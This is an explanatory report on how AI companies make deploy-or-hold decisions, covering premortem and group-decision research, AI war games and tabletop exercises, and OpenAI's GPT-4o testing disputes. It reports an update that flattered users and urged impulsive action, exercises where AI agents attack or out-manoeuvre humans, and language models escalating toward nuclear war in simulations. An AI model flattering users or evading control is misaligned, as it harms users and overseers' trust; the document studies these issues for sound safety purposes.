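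The best evidence on the quality of the reasons comes from a study of experienced staff. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared the premortem with ordinary brainstorming among 101 programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Senior faculty scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more useful changes to the plan.

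Gallop could also compare the teams' answers with something close to a correct answer, because the scenario came from a real project that had run into serious problems its planners had missed. The premortem teams identified more of those problems than the brainstorming teams did. This result supports the method and is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring accuracy. The evidence is thinner than 101 participants suggests, because people in the same team influence one another and there can have been no more than 25 teams. Gallop also counted only the real risks that teams found. For a release decision, a reviewer also has to know how many alarming but mistaken risks come with them, since each one takes time to rule out.

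Some further support comes from an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), as described in Dickinson's *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (2018). In it, 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms had to think of ways a client might have committed fraud. The premortem did better than brainstorming on both the number and the quality of the risks identified. An auditor's task resembles a safety reviewer's because both examine an account written by someone who wants it to pass.

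### Deadlines and unshared information

Deadlines affect a group partly by changing what its members talk about. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", which are problems where everyone knows the facts in favour of the worse option, but the facts against it are scattered among the members. Suppose that three reviewers all know the same four reassuring facts about a model, and each also knows two worrying facts that the others don't. Each reviewer arrives in favour of release. If they pooled everything, they would have four reasons to release and six to hold.

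Groups are bad at combining information that is divided among their members. In the original experiment, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of students choose between candidates for student president. Most groups picked the best candidate when every member had all the information, but few did when the same information was divided among them. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of this kind in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile, where members can identify the best answer only by combining what they know, were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information.

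Stasser and Titus's explanation is partly arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact has a probability *q* of mentioning it, a fact known to *n* people comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Suppose the three reviewers have plenty of time and *q* is 0.8. Each shared fact then has a 99 per cent chance of coming up, and each unshared fact has an 80 per cent chance. On average the group hears about four reassuring facts and about five worrying ones, and will probably hold. If a deadline cuts *q* to 0.2, the chances fall to 49 per cent for a shared fact and 20 per cent for an unshared one, so the group hears on average about two reassuring facts and one worrying one. The reviewers now lean towards release, although they know the same facts as before and nobody has concealed anything or argued in bad faith.

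The numbers are invented, and real discussions are not random draws, but in any such group, the less people say, the larger the relative advantage of what everybody already knows. Experiments suggest that time limits also change what people attend to. Karau and Kelly (1992) gave groups too little time, enough time or more than enough, and argued from the results that members under pressure concentrate on whatever seems most necessary for finishing the task. That can be useful when the important facts are obvious. In a later experiment by Kelly and Karau (1999), three-person groups had to decide which of two cholesterol drugs to market. Time pressure could make their decisions better or worse, depending on the members' initial preferences. A deadline makes a group rely more on its first impression, which is a problem mainly when that impression is wrong.

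When a challenge arrives may matter as well as how much time it gets. Connie Gersick (1988) followed eight task forces from start to finish. In Dickinson's account, each group settled into a way of working at its first meeting, kept to it until about halfway to the deadline, and then changed course abruptly. The groups were open to outside influence around the midpoint, and afterwards they mostly carried out what they had settled on. This was a small field study with no comparison condition, and the groups had longer than a few hours to finish their work. If the pattern holds for a two-day review, a critic who reports at the end of the first day has a better chance of changing the decision than one who reports an hour before it is made. The red team on Abbottabad reported well after the midpoint, in the last days of an eight-month investigation.

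A premortem seems well suited to bringing out unshared facts. People write alone before they hear what others think, and then each must read out something new, which raises *q* for the facts that only one person holds. The experiments on premortems did not use hidden profiles, so this is an inference from the procedure. A field experiment provides some direct evidence that the method works under time pressure. In it, 52 army cadets completed six timed challenges in teams, half of them after a premortem and half after the army's standard way of checking a plan. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the plan. This is one of the few studies that measured what happened after the decision, but a developer may not learn of a mistake for months, whereas cadets on an obstacle course learn of a foul at once.

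### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model can produce objections within seconds, and no employee has to risk their career by raising them. Chiang, Lu, Li and Yin (2024) tested a language model as a devil's advocate in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Groups made decisions with a recommendation from a separate AI system. The language model argued against that recommendation in some groups and against the majority's opinion in others. The version that argued against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on the AI system. It added little to people's reported workload, and they thought better of a devil's advocate that could reply to them than of one that couldn't.

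*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) studied 12 groups with unequal power, each made up of three senior members and one junior. Every group made decisions both with and without counterarguments from a language model. Members were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome when the model took part, and the junior members gained most. Satisfaction is a poor measure of a decision, as Schweiger's contented consensus groups showed. More interestingly, the study suggests that a model can spare junior members from having to be the first to disagree.

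Nemeth's objection applies fully to a language model acting as the critic, because everyone knows it is playing a part. Her experiments suggest that people would answer its arguments and keep their opinions. But much of what a reviewer needs from a critic is a list of things to check, such as missing tests, and that list is useful whoever writes it. A language model can provide one at the start of a short review, before the human reviewers have read the evidence. It can't include what only one tester knows unless that tester has written it down. If the critic is the model under review or an earlier version of it, its failure to mention a danger should count as very little evidence that the danger is absent.

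### From the laboratory to a release decision

Some of this research used students, but some used professionals. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-advancing middle managers who did strategic planning, and the studies by Gallop and Trotman had participants do tasks from their own line of work. Experts can also have the hidden-profile problem. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) showed members of medical teams different parts of a case and asked for a diagnosis. The teams brought up shared facts earlier and more often than facts that only one member knew.

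The larger differences are in the critic's situation. A student who criticises a stranger's flu plan loses nothing. At an AI company, the critic may be attacking months of a colleague's work in front of the person who decides on promotions, with a launch date already public. Methods that make dissent safe could be more useful there than in a laboratory, since more objections go unspoken, or they could equally be less useful, because people with a stake in the answer have more reason to dismiss an assigned critic. The experiments can't show which is true, as almost none of them gave participants anything to lose. Tabletop exercises come closer to the real pressures, but they usually have no comparison group.

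Practitioners who have used premortems on real projects are enthusiastic. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems by project teams at the Savannah River Site over almost eight years and concluded that the technique was far better at drawing out risks. Miller, who led an outside red team that reviewed military concepts for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007, recalls a couple of dozen reviews in which the premortem always taught the team something new. Both accounts come from people who had chosen the method, and neither had a comparison group of similar projects without premortems. Learning something new is also a low bar for a group of experts who have spent an hour looking for problems.

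The laboratory tasks also differ from a release decision in the information the group starts with. A student group gets a written case that contains everything relevant, while reviewers of an AI model have only what the testers had time to measure, and no method of discussion can supply a missing measurement. Even if Thiokol's engineers had held a perfect premortem on the evening before the Challenger launch, they would still have had no measurements of how well the O-rings spring back at temperatures as low as the forecast. The premortem might have led more engineers to say that they were afraid, but the managers had already heard this from two of them and might not have changed their decision.

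For a company with a day to decide, the experiments support modest use of these methods. A premortem takes well under an hour, and some evidence from people who do comparable work supports it, so there is little reason to skip it. The reviewers should first find out whether anyone who worked on the tests sincerely wants to hold, and let that person speak under their own name. If nobody does, they should assign a critic, preferably one whose objections the release team must answer in writing. The experiments don't show how much weight a company should give an objection that remains unresolved.

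## War games and tabletop exercises about AI release decisions

In a tabletop exercise, unlike a premortem, people act in an invented crisis, deal with the results and act again. For a deploy-or-hold decision, the players would ideally be the people who will eventually make it. Researchers have run many exercises about AI since 2018. The best-documented ones are mostly about how governments should respond to powerful AI, with a company's decision to release a particular model in the background.

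### How an exercise works

The organisers begin with the decision they want to test. A specific question, such as "Could anyone here postpone a launch on a Saturday?", helps them choose who should play and what should go wrong. "Would we release a dangerous model?" is too vague for that. In *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from 25 exercises with 743 trainees, most of them students. One lesson is that designers who did not first decide what to test tended to build exercises around subjects that interested them, and missed gaps in the trainees' skills.

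Each player gets a role with responsibilities, powers and a list of people to contact. Some also get private information, which creates a hidden profile. Because the organisers wrote these private facts, they can count afterwards how many the group heard.

Injects move the scenario forward. In the cybersecurity exercises, an inject could be an email, an alert or a news report, and some became useful only later. Software sent each one at a set time or when a team reached a milestone, such as reporting the incident. According to Vykopal and colleagues, designers find planning around milestones hard because they think in stories and have to ask what happens if the players never take the expected step. Injects also allow an incident that lasts weeks to fit into a few hours.

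An opposing team plays parties with other interests, such as a rival company, a hacker or a reporter. Its job is to make moves the organisers did not foresee. An umpire decides what each move achieves. For example, if the players order another test of the model, the umpire decides how long it takes and what it finds. A facilitator, who may be the same person, runs the discussion. Vykopal and colleagues warn that without a facilitator, nobody brings out disagreement or slows a premature consensus.

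The exercise ends with a debrief, where the players compare what they each knew and why they acted as they did. The debrief should start immediately, before they settle on a shared version of events.

### A 48-hour example

Suppose a company's leaders learn at noon on Wednesday that they must decide by noon on Friday whether to release a model or hold it. The exercise compresses these 48 hours into three hours. Company policy is to hold any model that can solve five or more of ten difficult hacking tasks, and the test results are due on Thursday. The players are the chief executive, the head of product, the head of safety, the lead tester and an outside assessor who can only advise. Two more people form the opposing team and play a rival company and a journalist.

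Three players have private information. The head of product knows that a delay would lose a large customer. The head of safety knows of a colleague who wants to hold the release but won't say so in a meeting. The lead tester knows that the tests used a model snapshot three weeks older than the one the company wants to ship.

The main inject arrives at hour 20. The model solved three tasks and failed three, and on the other four the testing software crashed before the model finished. Three out of ten is below the threshold, but if the model could have solved all four interrupted tasks, its true score is seven. Repeating those four tasks would take 30 hours, and 28 remain.

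The players may ask the umpire to repeat two of the tasks, which takes 15 hours. The umpire has decided in advance that the model will fail both. That result puts the model's true score between three and five, and even a five would require a hold. At hour 30, the opposing team's rival company announces its own launch.

The tests would finish two hours after the deadline, so the players have to find out whether anyone can grant a two-hour extension. They might also release the model to a few trusted customers, or declare that three solved tasks means a score of three. Before the debrief, the umpire asks each player to write down, alone, who had the power to hold the model and what would have happened if nobody had decided by noon. If the answers differ, the company has found a fault that it can correct the same week. If everyone assumed that the launch would go ahead by default, anyone who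 wanted to hold the model had to prove their case, regardless of the written policy. The organisers also check whether the tester ever mentioned the snapshot. If not, the players spent two days arguing about repeating tests on the wrong version of the model.

### Exercises that organisations have run on AI

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form role-play and became a tabletop game with firmer rules a year later. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues report on 43 games that its facilitators ran over about four years. Typically, four teams play the companies developing AI and governments such as those of the United States and China. All the teams try to build AI powerful enough to transform society. A game lasts four to five hours.

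A race usually developed between the companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that companies emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying its system. These findings come from the recollections of the three lead facilitators, which an independent party collected in a structured way. They are weak evidence about real companies, since playing a game about a race may itself lead players to neglect safety. Players do decide whether to deploy systems, but the game is about strategy and they have no test results to examine.

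The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, runs an exercise that comes closer to a release decision. Ω Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement for one session, lists the roles as the US government, a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The company's leadership and safety team are separate roles, so they can disagree. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and represents one to three months, and the session lasts three or four hours. The facilitator rolls dice when the outcome of a move is uncertain. The project's forecast of rapid AI progress drew on roughly 25 such exercises, according to *AI 2027*, a teaching guide to the forecast.

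In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes playing the AI in a simulation. His first instruction was to roll dice, because the player draws the AI's goals at random from a range that includes goals its makers would want and goals they would fear. The other players must make decisions about a system that may or may not be dangerous, and they can find out which it was in the debrief. This imitates the problem in a deploy-or-hold decision well, although the odds come from the organisers, not from a test.

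Most of what is known about the results comes from players. One player tried two altered versions of the game. In one, the US government was unusually alarmed and competent, it led a pause in AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government had these qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that an outcome can depend heavily on a single assumption made before play begins. Adler also concedes that his plans were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence, so a victory for the human players is not very reassuring.

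RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run the largest programme. Its "Day After" exercises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Girven, one of the researchers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Participants need no preparation. An expert briefs them on a crisis, and they discuss what to recommend to the president. In a second turn, the crisis changes unexpectedly, usually for the worse. They then review their first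 recommendations.

RAND has reported on three of the scenarios in most detail. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a race to AGI, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers biological weapons.

| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | What the players' advice depended on | Account |
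|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4, with 50 players | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later proves to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | Who was behind the attack | Smith and colleagues |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion AGI programme, then a US company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support | Whether the technical claims were true, and how much an early lead would matter | Predd and colleagues |
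| Viral Uplift | 10, with 119 players | The accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, while others race to acquire similar weapons | Whether AI changes the biological threat fundamentally, and whether to restrict models or pursue particular groups | Shenk and colleagues |

All three tested national strategy. In Two Moonshots, a company brings the government a claim about its system, and the players decide whether to believe it, but not whether the company should release anything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise on a possible loss of control at an AI company. That exercise also gave the players ambiguous intelligence, and it treated the problem as one of national security. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) used five more RAND exercises to study what businesses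 and civil society could do about the risks.

In Robot Insurgency, players who blamed China for the attack wanted to prepare for war, while those who blamed a rogue AI wanted rapid cooperation with China. A government could hardly do both, so the players looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. People deciding on a release can do the same. In the 48-hour example, the players could save the logs and start repeating the interrupted tests at once, since both steps are useful whether the model turns out to be safe or dangerous.

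Smith and colleagues based their findings on notes by observers, who picked out the issues that seemed to decide each discussion. The groups also differed a lot. All 11 players in the fourth run were current or former officials, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts. This variety helps to collect ideas, but the report doesn't show that players made better decisions after the exercise.

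### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US military's Millennium Challenge shows how organisers can weaken an opposing team until the exercise confirms the plan. It took place in July and August 2002, cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people, using both computer simulations and real troops. Joint Forces Command wanted to test new concepts for using superior information to fight a quick war. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded an imaginary enemy's forces in the Persian Gulf.

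Van Riper expected the Americans to intercept his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When the US fleet entered the Gulf, he attacked first, with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats that overwhelmed its defences. In the simulation he sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers restored the fleet and continued. They told the opposing team to leave its air-defence radars where US forces could destroy them, and forbade it to shoot at the aircraft bringing in American troops. When Van Riper found that his subordinates were receiving instructions that overrode his own, he gave up command of the team. The American side won, and officials said the exercise had validated the main concepts. Van Riper complained that its organisers had scripted it to produce that result.

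Pentagon leaders defended the restart. Ending the exercise on its first day would have wasted the remaining two weeks, and thousands of real troops were waiting to practise landings, which they could do only on certain dates. The organisers also had many other concepts to test, most of them unrelated to defending a fleet against missiles.

This is a fair argument for restoring the ships. A company would likewise reset its exercise if the opposing team leaked the test results in the first ten minutes and the launch collapsed, because the players would still need to practise the rest. But the argument is a weak reason for the restrictions that followed, at least if the exercise was also meant to show that the plan could defeat an enemy who was free to choose his moves. The command conceded in its final report that the constraints had led to a scripted ending that ensured an American victory.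 Training people and testing a plan are both reasonable aims, but a plan's success isn't evidence that it works if the organisers protected it from the opposing team.

To guard against this, a company's organisers can write down before play begins what would count as a failure of the release process. If they restart the exercise, they can record the first ending as a separate result. The umpire should work for someone other than the person who wrote the plan, and the opposing team should be able to add its own account to the final report.

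### What predicts good performance

There is little evidence on what separates teams that do well from teams that do badly. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) studied 23 teams, 76 learners in all, in exercises of about 90 minutes. Each team had up to 18 milestones to complete, such as investigating a suspicious connection or advising the victim of an attack.

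The researchers rated the thinking each milestone required on a scale from remembering a fact, through analysing a problem, to creating something new. They rated the team's emails to simulated colleagues and outsiders on the same scale. Teams were more likely to complete a milestone when the two ratings matched. Each step of mismatch (up to two) multiplied the odds of completing it by about 0.65, so a team with an even chance would fall to about 39 per cent after one step. A team could go wrong by asking for a broad investigation when it only needed to fetch a log, or by sending a polite acknowledgement when it needed to investigate.

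The effect explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in success. The researchers counted a lack of email as the worst mismatch, although a fifth of the records contained none, mostly because the task was simple. A statistical model that used the wording of the emails and the logs of the teams' actions predicted success much better than one that used only the ratings of the emails. Given one completed and one missed milestone, it would rate the completed one as more likely to succeed about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the ratings model.

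These findings are correlational, and success meant completing tasks that the organisers had set. In a deploy-or-hold exercise, the hardest part may be noticing that a task needs doing, such as asking which snapshot the testers used. The study still suggests that observers should record what the players ask for and when, because the emails and logs contained more information about the teams than the researchers' ratings did.

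### Language models as players

Organisers seldom have enough people to run an exercise many times, especially when the players are busy executives, and language models could take the missing roles. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a platform that In-Q-Tel, an investment firm serving US intelligence agencies, built for this purpose. Its language models can play open-ended war games or assist human players. With enough runs, an organiser could play the same scenario with and without one inject and compare the results.

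Language models may not play war games as people would. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to capture how different kinds of opponents would behave.

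Payne's own study used three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Twelve of the 21 games had an explicit deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its typical peak of escalation also rose under a deadline, from nuclear posturing to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Claude Sonnet 4's record fell from six wins in six open-ended games to two in six with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering in any game.

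The study can't show that time pressure makes decision-makers reckless. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other details. The games with deadlines included one about the survival of a regime and one about the fear of a first strike, and either situation might encourage escalation even without a deadline. Payne still attributes the change to the deadlines, because each model's behaviour was consistent across scenarios.

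The result is also hard to apply to a short review. The deadline limited the number of turns but not the time to think within each turn, and a player who is losing on the last turn has little left to protect and may as well gamble. Reviewers with 48 hours lack time to examine the evidence, and they will have to live with their decision afterward. An exercise should therefore continue past the launch, with a last stage set a month later, so that players don't act as if nothing after the launch matters.

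Payne thinks models could eventually play thousands of games, which would be useful only after researchers had compared their play with known patterns of human reasoning. For now, a language model is a reasonable choice to play a rival company or to draft injects, but it should not stand in for the chief executive if the aim is to learn what the chief executive would do.

### What an exercise can and cannot test

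Exercises are best at testing the organisation around a decision. They can show whether a tester's doubt reaches someone who can stop the release, how long that takes, and whether two people each believe the other has the final word. They can also expose missing capabilities. RAND's players wanted to shut down only the most vulnerable systems and found they did not know whether anyone could. A company might find that its plan relies on withdrawing a model from all internal users within an hour, which nobody has ever tried.

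An exercise cannot show whether the real model is dangerous, because the organisers invent the test results. In the 48-hour example, the model failed two more tasks because the umpire had decided that it would. The players' performance should therefore not change the probability *p* that the company's actual model is dangerous. A dry run of a real review uses evidence about an actual model, so it also tests whether the reviewers interpret real data correctly.

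Players can also learn the wrong lesson from a scenario. If the model turns out to be dangerous in every exercise, they learn that holding is always right and overlook what is lost by holding a safe model. The organisers can avoid this by preparing a dangerous-model and a safe-model version of the same scenario and choosing between them at random, much as the AI Futures exercise does with its dice. They should also repeat the exercise after a reorganisation or a change of policy, because different people may now have the authority to stop a launch.

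## GPT-4o and the testers who were overruled

In May 2024, some employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, complained that the company had squeezed the safety tests for the first launch of its GPT-4o model into about a week. In April 2025, expert testers thought an update to the model felt wrong. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively.

### The May 2024 launch

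The fullest account of the launch is a Washington Post report of July 2024, which the Sun Journal reprinted. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new preparedness policy, which called for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. OpenAI's leaders had already set a May launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

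A representative of the preparedness team agreed that the evaluations took a single week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said that a week was enough to complete them. The team had started preparing several weeks before the launch, with dry runs and human evaluators on standby in different cities, so the week of testing understates the work involved. Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, put the testing time at nine days. An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future.

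The results went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a new board that received a scorecard of risks and advised the company's leaders. The preparedness team had warned the group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The group could only advise, so the leaders who had set the date still made the decision.

The most useful precaution was a fallback plan. In April the representative agreed with senior executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. OpenAI would then lose much less by holding the new version. In the earlier example of the two errors, holding was the better choice once the chance of danger passed 1 per cent. If a fallback cuts the loss from holding by nine-tenths, that threshold drops to about 0.1 per cent. Reviewers who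 have a tested substitute ready can justify holding on much weaker evidence, provided that the substitute doesn't share the fault.

Employees complained that the company had treated the tests as an afterthought. They had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody in the Post's report claimed that the tests had missed a catastrophic danger.

### Shorter testing in 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test new models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, summarizing the report, says testers had six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats a quotation from one current tester, who called the change "reckless".

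Some complaints were about which models the testers examined. Testers can fine-tune a model, or train it further on specialised material, to find out how much a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. It also ran some safety tests on snapshots of models still in development, which a former technical employee called bad practice. The company replied that those snapshots were nearly identical to the final models.

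OpenAI defended its testing time by saying that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is a reasonable reply to a comparison of months with days alone, since software can run many test conversations at once. But automation only speeds up tests that somebody has already designed, and two weeks after the report, OpenAI released an update with a fault it had no test for.

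### The April 2025 update, step by step

The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own good. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a second account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff called the new version HH. Its review and release went roughly as follows:

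1. **Offline evaluations.** OpenAI ran the candidate models on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths and coding, and also tested their personality. HH generally did well.
2. **Expert spot checks.** Experienced model designers talked to HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that it felt slightly off.
3. **Safety evaluations.** These tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.
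4. **Small user trials.** In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.
5. **Launch.** The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April.
6. **Complaints.** Users quickly reported absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH.
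7. **Rollback.** Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The two accounts disagree about the order of the tests. OpenAI says the user trials came after the other checks, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the vibe check came after the trials. If OpenAI is right, it could have designed the trials to investigate the testers' worry. If Hill and Valentino-DeVries are right, the testers had the harder task of objecting to a version that users had already preferred.

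The rollback didn't fully remove the sycophancy either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because an older version would have lost its gains in maths, science and coding. If the testers had blocked HH, users would still have had GG, which was already sycophantic.

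### Why the objection lost

OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to set against the favourable ones. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and OpenAI's own Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. When outside testers tried an advanced voice mode for ChatGPT in 2024, some told the chatbot "I'll miss you" at the end. OpenAI then worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 users, which found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But OpenAI had not yet made its work on emotional reliance part of the release process.

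The user trial was a poor substitute because it repeated a bias from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. For HH, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring, and it believes this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The trial then judged HH partly by the same kind of rating. If people reward flattery in training, they'll probably reward it in a trial too, so the trial was not independent evidence that the training had gone well.

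OpenAI treated the good trial as a reason to dismiss the testers' unease, but a good trial is no reassurance about a fault that users like. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one update in five is seriously sycophantic, and that trials look good for 90 per cent of sycophantic updates and 70 per cent of sound ones, because users enjoy flattery. By Bayes' rule, a good trial raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 20 to 24 per cent. Now suppose that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of sycophantic updates and 20 per cent of sound ones. If their unease is independent of the trial result, it raises the chance further, to 49 per cent.

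Accounts differ on how precisely the testers described the problem. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The decision-makers had only a vague feeling to go on if OpenAI is right, but if the employees are right, they had a named fault that somebody could have checked for, for example by asking HH and a much older version about fifty bad business ideas.

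Even if the testers had made a precise objection, they had no defined power to stop the launch. OpenAI treated its safety evaluations as "blocking", but used its tests for behaviour such as deception more to track progress. By its own account, it asked whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and decided to launch. The burden of proof was on the people with doubts, as before the Challenger launch. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, thought this was the biggest mistake of the episode (Willison (2025)).

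OpenAI doesn't say how long the review of HH lasted, so outsiders can't tell whether it was rushed. A longer trial of the same kind might only have collected more approval from users.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination (invented facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when user trials look good;
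- add a trial phase for volunteers before some launches;
- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing;
- improve its offline evaluations and user trials, and add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the main GPT-5 model scores 0.052 on a sycophancy test, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). Early measurements on real conversations found that sycophancy was 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones. These measurements are better evidence than the test score, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which could make the model look less sycophantic on the test than it is. But the card's section on sycophancy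 gives no score at which OpenAI would have stopped the launch.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for related harms, covering how the model responds to emotional dependence and to signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI also ran them on the August version of ChatGPT's default model, which gave acceptable answers in about 51 per cent of the cases on emotional reliance and 27 per cent of those on mental health. The October version reached 98 and 93 per cent. OpenAI had chosen difficult cases, so these aren't failure rates in ordinary use, but they show that OpenAI released the August model, like HH, before anyone could measure an important weakness.

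OpenAI has kept both tests, and its July 2026 system card for GPT-Live, a voice system, reports results on emotional reliance and mental health. In August 2026 it published a safety document for an update to the models in ChatGPT, which fits its promise to explain changes between major launches.

The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is harder to verify, because a table of scores doesn't show what happens when a tester disagrees with the scores. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Some behavioural tests in that process can stop internal deployment, but the process covers alignment, not the personality problems that testers noticed in HH. OpenAI's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also followed internal safety tests, so it isn't evidence that an expert's unease would be enough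 to stop a launch.

The commercial pressure has continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo with the goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One of the measures that had favoured HH was whether users came back daily.

Later models seem less sycophantic. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* mentions outside research that found improvements over GPT-4o, including a study from the City University of New York and King's College London. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. By then, a California judge had ruled that 13 lawsuits over suicides and other harm among ChatGPT users should be consolidated, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports. Those cases can't all be blamed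 on the decision to overrule the testers, because HH was available for only a few days and its predecessor was also sycophantic.

### Giving an objection the power to delay

The 2025 case suggests that a company should decide, before a review starts, who can delay a launch because an expert is uneasy about it. A tester could be allowed to delay an update for two days, rather than veto it permanently, while the release team investigates the concern and answers it in writing. OpenAI's account gives no reason why the April update could not have waited until the following week, so a delay would probably have done little harm. But delaying an urgent security fix by two days could do more harm than the fault the tester suspects.

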